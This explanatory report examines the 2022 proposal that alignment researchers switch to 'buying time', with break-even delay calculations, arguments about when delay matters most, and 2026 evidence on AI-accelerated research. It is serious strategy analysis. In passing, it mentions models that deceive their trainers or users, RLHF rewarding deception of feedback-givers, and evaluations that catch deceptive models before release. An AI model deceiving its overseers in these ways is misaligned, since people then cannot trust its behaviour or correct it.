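# The 2022 argument that alignment researchers should switch to buying time

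## What did the 2022 argument propose?

In November 2022, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez argued that many of the technical researchers trying to make advanced AI safe should instead work on "buying time", which means delaying the arrival or deployment of dangerous AI so that people can do more safety work first. They were addressing a small community that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The community feared that AGI could escape human control and cause human extinction or something close to it, a danger it calls existential risk, or x-risk.

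The technical research is called alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as research into making AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to oversee and control it. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. The companies that train the most advanced models do both. This report calls those companies developers, where the 2022 authors wrote "labs".

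Larsen and his co-authors made their case in two posts. *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* appeared on 5 November on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. *Ways to buy time* followed on 12 November and listed things people could do.

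Few people worked on alignment in 2022. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated, organisation by organisation, that there were roughly 300 full-time technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and another 100 or so people working on governance, policy and other non-technical questions. Teams were small, with about 20 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind and 15 at Anthropic by his estimate. One reader of the first post compared the 300 with perhaps 30,000 people trying to advance AI capabilities, though another thought that only about 3,000 of those were really pushing the frontier. McAleese's recount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the technical side had doubled to about 600 and the non-technical side had grown to about 500.

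Larsen spent the summer of 2022 in SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established researchers. While there he wrote most of a long survey of the field with Eli Lifland, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). In it he put the existential risk from AGI at about 70%, and he already held that "pushing timelines back is very important", timelines being estimates of how long remains before AGI. Wasil came from another field. According to his Lawfare biography, he held a research fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, where he studied uses of technology in mental health care. Jimenez, a Columbia graduate, had led programmes to build up AI safety research at American and Indian universities, according to the Center for AI Policy, work the field calls community-building.

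The proposal did not mean giving up on technical work. The same month, Wasil and Jimenez were launching the contests described in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, which offered prizes of up to $100,000 for ideas on two technical alignment problems. Larsen had commented on the plans.

The posts came just before AI became a subject of everyday conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, eighteen days after the second post. When Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied to *Ways to buy time*, his example of a model that seemed to do what its users asked was InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. Funding for AI safety was also about to change, because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the field's largest backers, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The authors noted in the second post that they had written it before the crisis and thought its points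 still stood.

### The claim and its numbers

Larsen and colleagues argued that, on the margin, "more alignment researchers should work on 'buying time' interventions", and fewer should continue with technical research or their other current projects. Their claim was about what the next person choosing a project should pick, given what everyone else was already doing. They also argued that more people should start their planning by asking how to lengthen timelines, how to make developers more concerned about existential risk, and what clear steps to offer those developers, rather than how to solve the technical problem.

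They estimated that roughly 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the technical problem, and thought the share should be roughly 50%, with the other half buying time. They also estimated that about 90% of competent community-builders were doing the usual job of recruiting future alignment researchers, and thought that share should fall to about 70%. In the post's summary, they gave the targets as ranges, with 40 to 60% of researchers and 20 to 40% of community-builders buying time.

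On McAleese's count of 300 researchers, going from 80% to 50% means that about 90 people change what they do. That is a modest number of people but three in ten of the field, so it is hard to call the change marginal. Advice that suits the next person who has to choose may not hold for all 90, because the value of each switch depends on what earlier switchers have achieved and how much research has stopped.

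The starting figure is also uncertain. The authors counted much technical work as buying time, including papers that test a theoretical worry by experiment. One reader commented on the LessWrong post that, under such a broad definition, close to half of the alignment community was probably already buying time, since most safety staff at AI developers would qualify. If that reader was right, the field had already reached the target, and the proposal amounted to a call to do such work more deliberately.

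### Assumptions and reasons

The authors stated their background assumptions. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years. They thought alignment was hard, since it was unlikely to happen by default and current approaches seemed unlikely to work. They also believed that earlier attempts to buy time fell far short of what one would see in a world on course to succeed, which left room for much more ambitious projects.

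The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, because an extra year is much less useful to someone who thinks an existing alignment programme will probably succeed on schedule. In his survey with Lifland, Larsen doubted that Anthropic's interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts, would scale up to AGI. He also could not see how OpenAI's plan would deal with a model that deceives its trainers.

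From there they gave four reasons for the switch:

- A delay multiplies, because postponing AGI by one year gives every alignment researcher another year.
- Some kinds of delay add the extra time just before AGI, when the field is largest and the available systems most resemble the final ones.
- Many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research, a field in which the authors thought a few exceptional people produce most of what matters.
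- The same work has side benefits, such as more trust between developers and a greater willingness to pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safe.

### From worried developers to more time

The authors thought talks and papers could delay AGI by influencing the people who build it. In their view, timelines depended largely on how concerned leaders and researchers at AI developers were about existential risk, and on whether those people had feasible ways to address it. The second post added a third factor, how much developers would have to give up to take those steps. The plan called for both raising concern and offering feasible actions, because a worried researcher with no alternative to offer will probably carry on as before, and a ready-made safety policy has no effect in a company where nobody sees the need for it.

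Where both were present, the authors expected developers to do less capabilities research, meaning less scaling up of models and fewer improvements to algorithms. Developers would also agree with one another to share safety work, avoid racing and hold back AGI until it was safe to deploy. They would hesitate longer before scaling an existing model and publish fewer of their advances. For example, Google's language model PaLM gained about 15% in speed from running certain layers in parallel, and the authors thought it would probably have missed that gain if nobody had published the technique.

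The proposal relies on voluntary choices inside a handful of companies. Governments hardly feature in it, and the authors admitted that they had little experience with that side. David Johnston, replying to the first post, asked why they did not call the work "persuading AI researchers", since persuasion was the direct aim and delay only one possible result. His question is fair, because a persuaded researcher might move to a safety team, which helps but does little to slow AI development. The authors had partly anticipated this, saying that most of the benefit of nearly all the work they had in mind came from the delay, and that a label such as "outreach" would have left out some governance work. They made one important exception for tests that stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system, which buy time but whose main benefit may be preventing the end of the world.

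### Seven kinds of work

*Ways to buy time* described seven kinds of intervention. It named three as the most important and, separately, three that could absorb many talented people.

| Kind of work | Why it might buy time | Most important three | Room for many people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct outreach to AGI researchers | Some have not heard the basic arguments; others have doubts that a conversation could address | Yes | |
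| New resources that make the risks concrete | Many researchers want evidence from experiments, not theory alone | | Yes |
| Demonstrations of dangerous abilities and alignment failures | A clear failure may convince people whom arguments do not | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking proposed alignment methods | Researchers who expect a current method to work see less need for caution | | Yes |
| Coordination events | Safety-minded people at different organisations meet and start to collaborate | Yes | |
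| Support for developers' safety and governance teams | Insiders can push for policies that slow research and reduce racing | | |
| Safety standards for developers | A policy adopted by one company may spread to others | | |

The proposed outreach consisted of talks at the companies, better reading material and, above all, individual conversations. In these conversations, someone who knew the alignment arguments well would find out what a particular AGI researcher doubted. Non-technical people could organise the meetings, but the authors wanted technical people to lead the discussion.

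The new resources were mostly papers. One example to follow was Lauro Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. As Larsen and Lifland describe the experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right. Alignment theorists had already suggested that a system might learn an unintended goal, and the experiment gave them a small example to show sceptical engineers.

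For demonstrations, researchers would look for problems of this kind in the most capable models. The leading example was Beth Barnes's project at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to build evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. In one hypothetical case, a developer called Magma is about to release a model when the Center's test finds that the model actively deceives people in certain situations, so Magma postpones the release and works on a fix. In the best case, according to the first post, a result would be so compelling that several developers slowed down, delaying AGI by years.

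The fourth kind of work was aimed at researchers who accepted that alignment was a problem but thought they had the answer. The authors wanted critics to focus on methods that the developers took seriously, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. Critics argued that this method rewards a model for deceiving the person who gives the feedback. The authors said that such objections already circulated in office conversations and on LessWrong but didn't reach the people who mattered at the companies.

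The other three kinds had more to do with institutions. For events, the authors cited an interpretability retreat that Anthropic had organised and imagined longer residencies that would bring AGI researchers and alignment researchers together. Supporting safety teams could include joining them. As models for standards, they cited Anthropic's commitment not to publish capabilities beyond the state of the art, and a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with a project close to AGI and assist it instead.

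Only demonstrations appeared on both of the authors' lists. They thought that one or two very capable teams could cover the coordination events, that five or more could usefully work on demonstrations, and that the projects with the least potential for harm should have the most people. All three kinds of work with room for many people are technical, so most of the 90 or so researchers who switched would have kept running experiments and writing papers, but for different readers. The proposal is therefore less drastic than the first post's title suggests, and much of the expected delay depends on whether papers and demonstrations can change what a company does.

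### The authors' own warnings

Larsen and colleagues warned in the first post that many of the interventions had serious downside risks and had a chance of working only if people carried them out extremely well. They drew a chart comparing the impact of time-buying work and technical research for people of different ability, and added in the caption that both curves should dip below zero, because either kind of work can do net harm.

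The second post described the risks more specifically. Clumsy or disrespectful outreach could make AGI researchers lose respect for the alignment community or leave them confused about what the worry was. Events that brought the two groups together might produce new capabilities insights and so bring AGI closer. Safety-minded people who took jobs at developers might end up speeding up those companies' work. The authors wanted anyone attempting such work to be able to notice when it was accelerating AGI or damaging their own ability to think clearly. By then, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had replied to the first post that the world would get a lot worse if more people followed its advice. The authors linked to his comment, agreed with many of his concerns, and asked readers to understand them deeply before starting and to get in touch before trying anything risky.

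They worried much less about overshooting, because they thought the community emphasized technical research so heavily that its culture was unlikely to swing too far the other way.

Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that a less careful developer might reach AGI first if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic slowed down. He and his co-authors guessed that these three and a few similar organisations had a lead of more than six months, and they regarded measures that slowed the whole field as good in any case. But they conceded that the trade-off was real.

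## Does a year of delay outweigh the research given up for it?

Larsen and colleagues gave only one sentence to their first reason for switching, that the benefit of a delay multiplies across the whole field. The day after they published, a commenter called Emrik worked through this argument under the copy Akash Wasil had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Emrik treated the total amount of alignment research as the number of researchers, times the amount each does in a year, times the years left before AGI. To keep the sum simple, suppose that everyone works at the same rate, though in fact researchers differ a great deal. Someone with n years left who stays in research adds n researcher-years, a researcher-year being one person's alignment research for one year. If the same person works on delay instead and postpones AGI by m years, each of the p people doing research gains m years.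 Switching pays when

m × p > n

which is the same as saying that the delay must be longer than n ÷ p. This is the break-even delay.

The 2022 figures are 300 technical researchers, with 80% of them, or 240, working directly on the problem. If AGI is ten years away, the middle of the 2022 range, the break-even delay is 10 ÷ 240 of a year, or about 15 days. It falls to about 3 days if AGI is two years away.

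The second figure doesn't make short timelines a reason to switch, because someone with two years left also has only a fifth as much time to cause the delay as someone with ten. In both cases the person must delay AGI by about a day and a half for each year of work. Doubling the number of researchers, however, halves the delay needed.

A day and a half is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it has to be a delay that would not have happened otherwise. It is also an average over the work's possible outcomes, and often the work will achieve nothing. A person with a 1% chance of postponing AGI by a little over four years just reaches the 15 days. Any chance that the work brings AGI closer lowers the average.

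### From one researcher to ninety

The proposal would leave 150 people on direct work instead of 240. In ten years, 240 people do 2,400 researcher-years of work. It would take 150 people sixteen years to do the same amount, so the 90 who switch would have to delay AGI by six years between them. If one person switching alone needs to add 15 days, multiplying that by 90 gives only three and three-quarter years, which is too low.

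| Researchers who switch | Left doing research | Total delay needed | Delay needed from the last to switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | 15 days | 15 days |
| 30 | 210 | 1.4 years | 20 days |
| 60 | 180 | 3.3 years | 27 days |
| 90 | 150 | 6 years | 39 days |

The last column rises because each researcher who switches leaves fewer people to use the extra time, and because once earlier switchers have gained some delay, the next person has more years of research to give up.

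Each new person can probably cause less delay than the last, as Emrik expected, because the first few will take the best opportunities. Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that if researchers leave now, the field will also understand less about alignment by the time the delay comes.

They also estimated in a footnote that an hour of a researcher's time spent on delay would, on average, gain between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They considered some of their assumptions conservative, and said they were revising the estimate and hoped to post it. The revised estimate was not in *Ways to buy time* a week later, and they do not seem to have published it since. Without the calculation, nobody can check its most doubtful number, which is how much delay an hour of effort causes.

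If we leave out the quality adjustment and assume that 240 researchers share the hours gained, the estimate implies that someone who spends ten years on time-buying work delays AGI by 23 to 76 days, more than the 15 days needed to make up for the lost research. Ninety people would delay it by 5.6 years at 23 days each, slightly less than the six years needed, or by almost 19 years at 76 days each. The low end of the estimate therefore supports the next person switching but not all 90, even if the ninetieth is as effective as the first.

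This reasoning counts the 90 as lost to research, which is too harsh, since most of them would still be doing technical work. *Ways to buy time* expected some of that work to help research directly, for instance by stating problems precisely enough for engineers to work on them. Spencer Becker-Kahn, who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, had more or less always seen technical safety work on near-term systems as a way of buying time.

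Suppose the switchers' new work is half as useful to alignment research as their old work. Losing the 90 then amounts to losing 45 researchers, and the delay needed falls from six years to 2.3. For a single switcher, it falls to about a week. The actual fraction must vary a lot, from almost zero for someone who organises a retreat to nearly one for someone who writes a paper on deception in language models.

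The formula also treats time-buying work and research as independent, but Emrik expected each to help the other. This can count against a large switch, because the plan needs feasible safety measures to offer worried developers, and alignment researchers produce many of them. If more than a third of those researchers leave, there will be fewer measures to offer.

### Does it matter how many people are building AI?

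Linch, the reader who had compared 300 alignment researchers with 30,000 people advancing AI, found the argument appealing but reasoned that buying time should be 100 times less efficient than research. By this reasoning, a person would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research to make the switch worthwhile.

Emrik replied that the break-even point doesn't depend on how many people are building AI. An average member of a field of 300 does about 0.3% of its work, so that person breaks even by delaying AI by 0.3% of a year for every year spent buying time.

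Linch then argued that developers would gladly adopt a safety method that was easy to use, and might even say thank you if alignment were as simple as installing a free software package. But asking people to hold off on building AGI goes against their interests, and Linch expected this to take more effort the more people have a stake in AGI, including people outside research whose livelihoods depend on AI. Emrik agreed that these were fair points, but added that when there are more AGI researchers, a good argument can reach more people and rules that cover all of them have more impact. Emrik then admitted to having lost track of the probabilities.

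Emrik and Linch were answering different questions, and their answers are compatible. Emrik was right that the break-even delay does not depend on the number of people building AI, since that number is not in the formula. But a delay of 15 days in ten years means slowing progress by one part in 240. If 30,000 people contribute equally to that progress, the switcher has to cancel out the work of about 125 of them for the whole ten years, which is close to the factor of 100 that Linch started from. If only 3,000 people are responsible for the progress, the number is about 12.

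Whether 125 is achievable depends on the method. Nobody is likely to persuade that many people to quit one at a time, and the companies would also have to leave the posts empty. But a publication policy or a postponed release affects everyone at a company at once, so a small team that brought one about could reach the figure. Linch's second point still applies, because companies will resist a policy harder the more they stand to lose from it. The multiplier is therefore a reason to prefer work that changes what a whole organisation does, and it gives little support to outreach that only changes individual minds.

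The exchange left out recruitment. Total research is the number of researchers multiplied by the time they have, so 1% more researchers is worth as much as 1% more time. For a field of 240 with ten years to go, that means two or three recruits or a delay of 36 days. A LessWrong reader of Larsen and colleagues similarly argued that the alignment community was so small that doubling it would be relatively easy, while buying time meant getting many actors to stop doing something they had incentives to do. For someone who is good at recruiting, delay therefore has to outweigh the work of several new researchers rather than one.

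### Crowded fields and early ideas

The calculation so far counts 240 researchers working for ten years the same as 150 working for sixteen. But economists have found that research output usually rises less than proportionally with the resources put into it. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled estimates of this relationship and found an average elasticity of around 0.2, so 10% more resources produced only about 2% more knowledge. One reason is that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

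If alignment research behaved the same way, going from 240 people to 150 would cut its yearly output by only 9%, and one extra year, rather than six, would make up for the loss. A single researcher who switched would break even at about 3 days of delay.

But those estimates come from the literature on economic growth and may not apply to a few hundred people in a young field with many untried ideas. Sequeira and Neves also found higher values when studies measured resources by labour, which is the relevant measure here. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why adding people cannot always replace time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some improvements have to be built and tested before anyone can start on the next. But he thinks a shortage of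 researchers and other resources was usually the tighter limit in the past. For a field as small as alignment was in 2022, the break-even delay is probably between 3 and 15 days.

This helps the 2022 argument less than it seems to, because capabilities research may be just as crowded. Removing one of its 30,000 researchers would then slow AI by less than a 30,000th, and someone who switched would still have to cancel out the work of about 125 people. Crowding does weaken the case for recruitment, since an extra alignment researcher would also add less.

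Emrik raised the concern that research can compound. A useful but difficult idea spreads slowly at first, and each person who learns it makes others more likely to take it seriously. An idea that arrives early has more time to improve everyone else's work, so the years of research someone gives up by switching now might be worth more than the years a delay adds later. Emrik acknowledged that much time-buying work, such as outreach, also compounds, and did not know how to weigh the two.

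*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models a field whose total stock of work grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If someone raises that stock by 1% today, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. If one of 240 researchers in such a field leaves for a year, the field falls behind by a 240th of a year's growth, and a delay of a day and a half makes up for it. The delay needed would be the same in a field that does not grow at all.

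Compounding therefore removes an advantage that Emrik had claimed for delay, but it does not increase the delay a switcher must cause beyond the original calculation. If the field will grow tenfold whatever anyone does now, a later delay gives time to ten times as many people, so the switcher needs to cause only a tenth as much delay. If the field grows because of the research that switchers would abandon, that reduction does not apply. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between this model and one in which present work has no effect on future work.

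Some kinds of research compound much more than others. Toby Ord argued in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project that early effort is most valuable when it changes a field's direction, builds lasting skills or influence, or brings in more people. He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it decades too early, because they could easily pick the wrong problem. By this reasoning, someone founding a new line of alignment research gives up much more by leaving than someone doing a narrow study that will soon be out of date. Ord counted political influence among the things worth building early, so his argument can also support time-buying work.

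AI assistants could make early research even more valuable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a future in which human experts manage AI systems that do most of the research, and the systems achieve more when their managers understand the subject better. If what a researcher learns today is worth ten times as much in output later, as in the paper's illustrative figure, the break-even delay would be about five months instead of 15 days. But if the delay came while those assistants were at work, each extra day would also be worth more, which would remove much of the difference.

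Returns to research also diminish as more of it is done. Nobody knows whether alignment will take a thousand researcher-years or a million. For problems of such uncertain difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling adds about the same amount. This barely changes the 15 days for a single switcher, because research and delay both add to the same total.

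Diminishing returns to research matter more for a large switch with an uncertain result. Suppose the 90 people who switch have an even chance of delaying AGI and otherwise achieve nothing. A twelve-year delay if they succeed would give the required average of six years. With logarithmic returns that isn't enough, because the research lost if they fail matters more than the same amount gained if they succeed. They would need a delay of about fifteen and a half years. The more all-or-nothing the methods are, the weaker the case for moving so many people at once.

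### Is time the right thing to count?

A LessWrong commenter, TW123, agreed with many of the points made by Larsen and colleagues but objected to framing them in terms of time. TW123 argued that there will always be more to do to make AI systems reliable, so there will be no moment at which alignment is solved unless someone can prove that a system is beneficial, which TW123 thought highly unlikely. Another reader replied that Larsen and colleagues only needed a definition of "solved", such as a less than 10% chance of AI killing more than a billion people within five years of AGI. TW123 did not object to such a target but found it odd to call reaching it "solving the problem".

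This part of the objection barely weakens the calculation. Extra research can keep lowering the risk without ever eliminating it, and Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model applies equally well to a risk that falls gradually.

TW123's other, more serious complaint was that the 2022 argument treated better coordination and greater concern at the companies as side benefits of buying time. TW123 thought they should be central, because developers might not adopt any alignment method without them. Emrik's formula has no term for whether anyone uses the research.

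The authors listed safety measures they wanted developers to adopt, and estimated about a 20% chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would use each one if either built AGI within a few years. If the value of research is proportional to the amount done times the chance that developers use it, raising that chance from 20% to 21% would be worth as much as adding six months to a ten-year timeline. That is more than ten times the delay a single switcher needs to cause. Some time-buying work could therefore be well worth doing for its effect on adoption, even if it caused no delay.

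TW123 and Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, instead called such work "improving contributing factors", a term from the study of complex systems. The term covers anything that makes a good outcome more likely, such as a company culture in which people take unlikely failures seriously, so it is broader than David Johnston's "persuading AI researchers". Another commenter wanted to split the category into evaluations, governance and outreach, and regarded evaluations as mostly a branch of technical alignment research.

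Larsen and colleagues had tried other frames and found that asking how to gain time gave them more useful ideas. That question may well be a good way to come up with projects. The three-way split is better for choosing between them, because it lets a person ask what each project would change and how likely it is to succeed.

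## Does it matter when the extra time comes?

The break-even calculation treats every day of delay as equally useful. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year just before AGI, which they called "end time", would be worth far more than an earlier year. In their example, an evaluation reveals misalignment in a model that would go on to improve itself, so the developer holds the model back and warns rival developers. While they all wait, researchers can study a system close to AGI that nobody has released.

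The authors gave six reasons for valuing this period. Every alignment researcher would get the extra time, the field would be at its largest, and researchers would understand the problem better. The extra time would also allow more serial research, in which each step depends on the result of the last, so hiring more people does not speed it up. Researchers would have AI assistants, and the authors guessed that a year of work with these might be worth 5 to 10 ordinary years. Finally, researchers would know which architectures and training methods developers were going to use for AGI, so they could design safety measures for those systems.

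Some people in the field thought serial research was the bottleneck. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, argued in 2022 that research that advances both safety and capabilities can do harm overall, because it leaves fewer years for serial alignment work.

As the authors acknowledged, an early slowdown, such as one where developers publish fewer of their advances, offers only the first four benefits. The case for preferring end time therefore rests on the assistants and the known architectures.

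### What "later" means

One LessWrong commenter asked what it could mean for the extra time to come "later". Any delay moves AGI to a later date, so the added calendar year always falls at the end.

"Later" refers to the stage AI has reached. Suppose that without intervention, useful AI research assistants would arrive in 2030 and AGI in 2032. Developers could lose a year through slower progress in the 2020s or hold back a finished system for a year in 2032.

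| | No delay | Slower progress in the 2020s | Release held back in 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful assistants arrive | 2030 | 2031 | 2030 |
| AGI arrives | 2032 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Years of research without assistants | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Years of research with assistants | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total, if a year with assistants counts as 5 | 18 | 19 | 23 |
| Total, if a year with assistants counts as 2 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

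Both delays give a larger and more experienced field another year before AGI, so the first four reasons apply to both. Only the late delay adds a year with assistants. If a year with assistants counts as five years without them, the late delay gains five times as much research as the early one.

This changes the break-even delay of 15 days. A researcher who switches in 2022 now gives up the equivalent of 18 ordinary years of work, because the last two years would have been so productive. For 240 people to make up that work, the delay must be about 27 days if the extra time comes early, or between five and six days if it comes at the end.

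### Spending a lead too soon

Mau, another LessWrong commenter, thought the phrase "buying time" hid this difference. Slowing AI in 2022 would mostly add time before the end, and it might reduce end time if cautious developers slowed down and gave up their lead over less cautious ones.

Suppose a cautious developer is six months ahead. If it slows down by six months in the 2020s, the world gains six months of ordinary research, but the developer can no longer hold back its own AGI without a rival overtaking it. If it had kept the lead, it could have spent those six months doing research with AI assistants. At five months of ordinary research for each month with assistants, that equals 30 months, so the early slowdown leaves the field with two years' less research.

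A slowdown that affects all developers equally does not have this cost. A lead is also hard to save, since a rival may close the gap for unrelated reasons long before the end. But Mau's argument is a good reason not to persuade only the most receptive companies to slow down early. Mau preferred to set up standards, regulation and agreements in advance to limit racing when AGI is close, so the time gained would be end time.

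Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. But he considers only the interests of people who already exist, and does not address which timing would minimise existential risk. Larsen and his co-authors were mainly trying to prevent extinction, so Bostrom's conclusion does not apply to their question.

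Older work on existential risk seems to favour acting early. Cotton-Barratt argued that, all else being equal, people should prefer to do risk-reducing work sooner, partly because more people will be doing it later. Ord also discussed serial depth, the number of steps that each depend on the one before, in the 2014 piece on the timing of such work. A long chain of these steps is a reason to start soon.

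These arguments are about when to do research, while the case for end time is about when to delay AI. If the field is much larger in ten years, one more researcher will matter less then than now, but one more month for the whole field will matter more. Ideally, people would do research early and the delay would come late. That counts against leaving research in 2022 to slow AI in 2023, but not against leaving it to prepare an evaluation or agreement that could hold back a dangerous system years later.

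### Would progress catch up after a pause?

A common objection to pausing AI development is that it creates an "overhang". If developers stop training new models while factories keep making chips and people keep producing data, developers can use what has accumulated when the pause ends. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause, which cancels part of the delay.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the loss. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, treats progress in AI software as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power for research raised to the power 0.45. If computing power doubles every year, labour stays constant, and AGI is two years of research away, a one-year pause will delay AGI by about seven months instead of twelve.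 If AGI is ten years away, the same pause will delay it by less than three weeks, because after a decade of growth in computing power, developers can make up the missed year's work quickly.

The catch-up can also shorten the most valuable period. In the timeline above, the final two years with assistants would shrink to about 19 months. The total would be about 17 ordinary years of alignment research if the pause came just before the assistants arrived and about 21 if it came just after, compared with 18 with no pause. At two to one, the earlier pause would roughly break even.

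The model probably exaggerates the catch-up from an early pause. It assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate whether or not they have better AI models to sell, and investors would be unlikely to fund that for long. It also treats chips as a substitute for time, although some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Limiting computing power itself would leave a smaller stockpile of chips, and Tadepalli thinks recent evidence favours regulation that restricts computing power for research. But the model omits larger training runs, which would let developers recover more. The objection is therefore serious for an early pause that does not restrict chip-making, but much weaker for a delay at the end, when researchers already have the assistants and can use them throughout.

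### What is a year with AI assistants worth?

By late 2026 there was some evidence on the guess of 5 to 10 years. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of that acceleration.

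The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

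A doubling looks far short of 5 to 10, but it measures the pace of the whole company's progress, which also depends on chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked back from that pace to the speed of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

- Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. Training runs were not growing faster than before, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast.
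- Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers must have been working about 4 to 9 times as fast.
- Researchers find the easy improvements first. To keep up the new pace after several months of it, they may now need to be about 10 times as fast.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier staff survey at the company was weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Tadepalli also argues that a company with faster researchers would give them more computing power for experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this is taken into account. The speed-up in labour would then be smaller than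 Cotra estimated.

Even if Cotra is right, the same model implies that researchers who work 4 to 9 times as fast produce only two to three times as much, because they still have to wait for experiments. Alignment research that involves training and testing large models would gain about that much, while theoretical work that needs little computing power could gain more. As of late 2026, a year with assistants is probably worth two or three ordinary years for much of the field, so the last row of the table is closer to the truth than the one above it. But Larsen and his co-authors were guessing about the assistants available just before AGI, which may be considerably better.

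The assistants may also make serial research less of a bottleneck. Cotra compares the effect to a bubble where researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much. If that is right, a month of end time would contain far more serial thinking than a month in 2022, although experiments would not run any faster.

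### Does safety gain as much as capabilities?

Larsen and colleagues said their guess held only if either the assistants helped alignment more than capabilities or people could buy time once the assistants existed.

Little evidence so far suggests that the first half of the condition holds. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and some of the hardest alignment questions have none. An assistant can test whether a program runs faster, but no equally simple test shows whether a model is honest or only appears to be. The resources a company devotes to safety also matter. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

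Suppose AI doubles the pace of capabilities research but makes alignment research only one and a half times as fast. A final stage before AGI that would have taken two years then takes one, and researchers get less alignment work done in it than they would have without AI, a year and a half's worth instead of two. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the total amount of alignment work stays the same.

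Either way, each month of delay at that stage gains more than an ordinary month of safety research, so the second half of the condition is the important one. But the developer also loses more progress by delaying then. If a company is moving at twice its old speed, a one-month pause sets it back by what used to be two months of progress.

### How close is the end?

The authors put AGI 5 to 15 years away, which is late 2027 to late 2037 counting from November 2022. Several forecasts made after METR's assessment fall at the start of that range or slightly before it. Cotra says that if the acceleration feeds on itself, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd extends Anthropic's internal data and expects its model Claude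 to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks research there could be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

These forecasts extend a short and uncertain trend. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts thought that AI able to replace human researchers would probably at least triple the pace of progress, but some people with strong forecasting records were much more sceptical. However, some recent forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date and that people should plan for a wide range.

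If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, almost any delay from now on is end time. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that people may neglect scenarios in which AI comes soon, even though nobody will have time to deal with them later. Anyone who wants to save a delay for the end also has to recognise the end when it comes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

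## Who should switch, and what would research lose?

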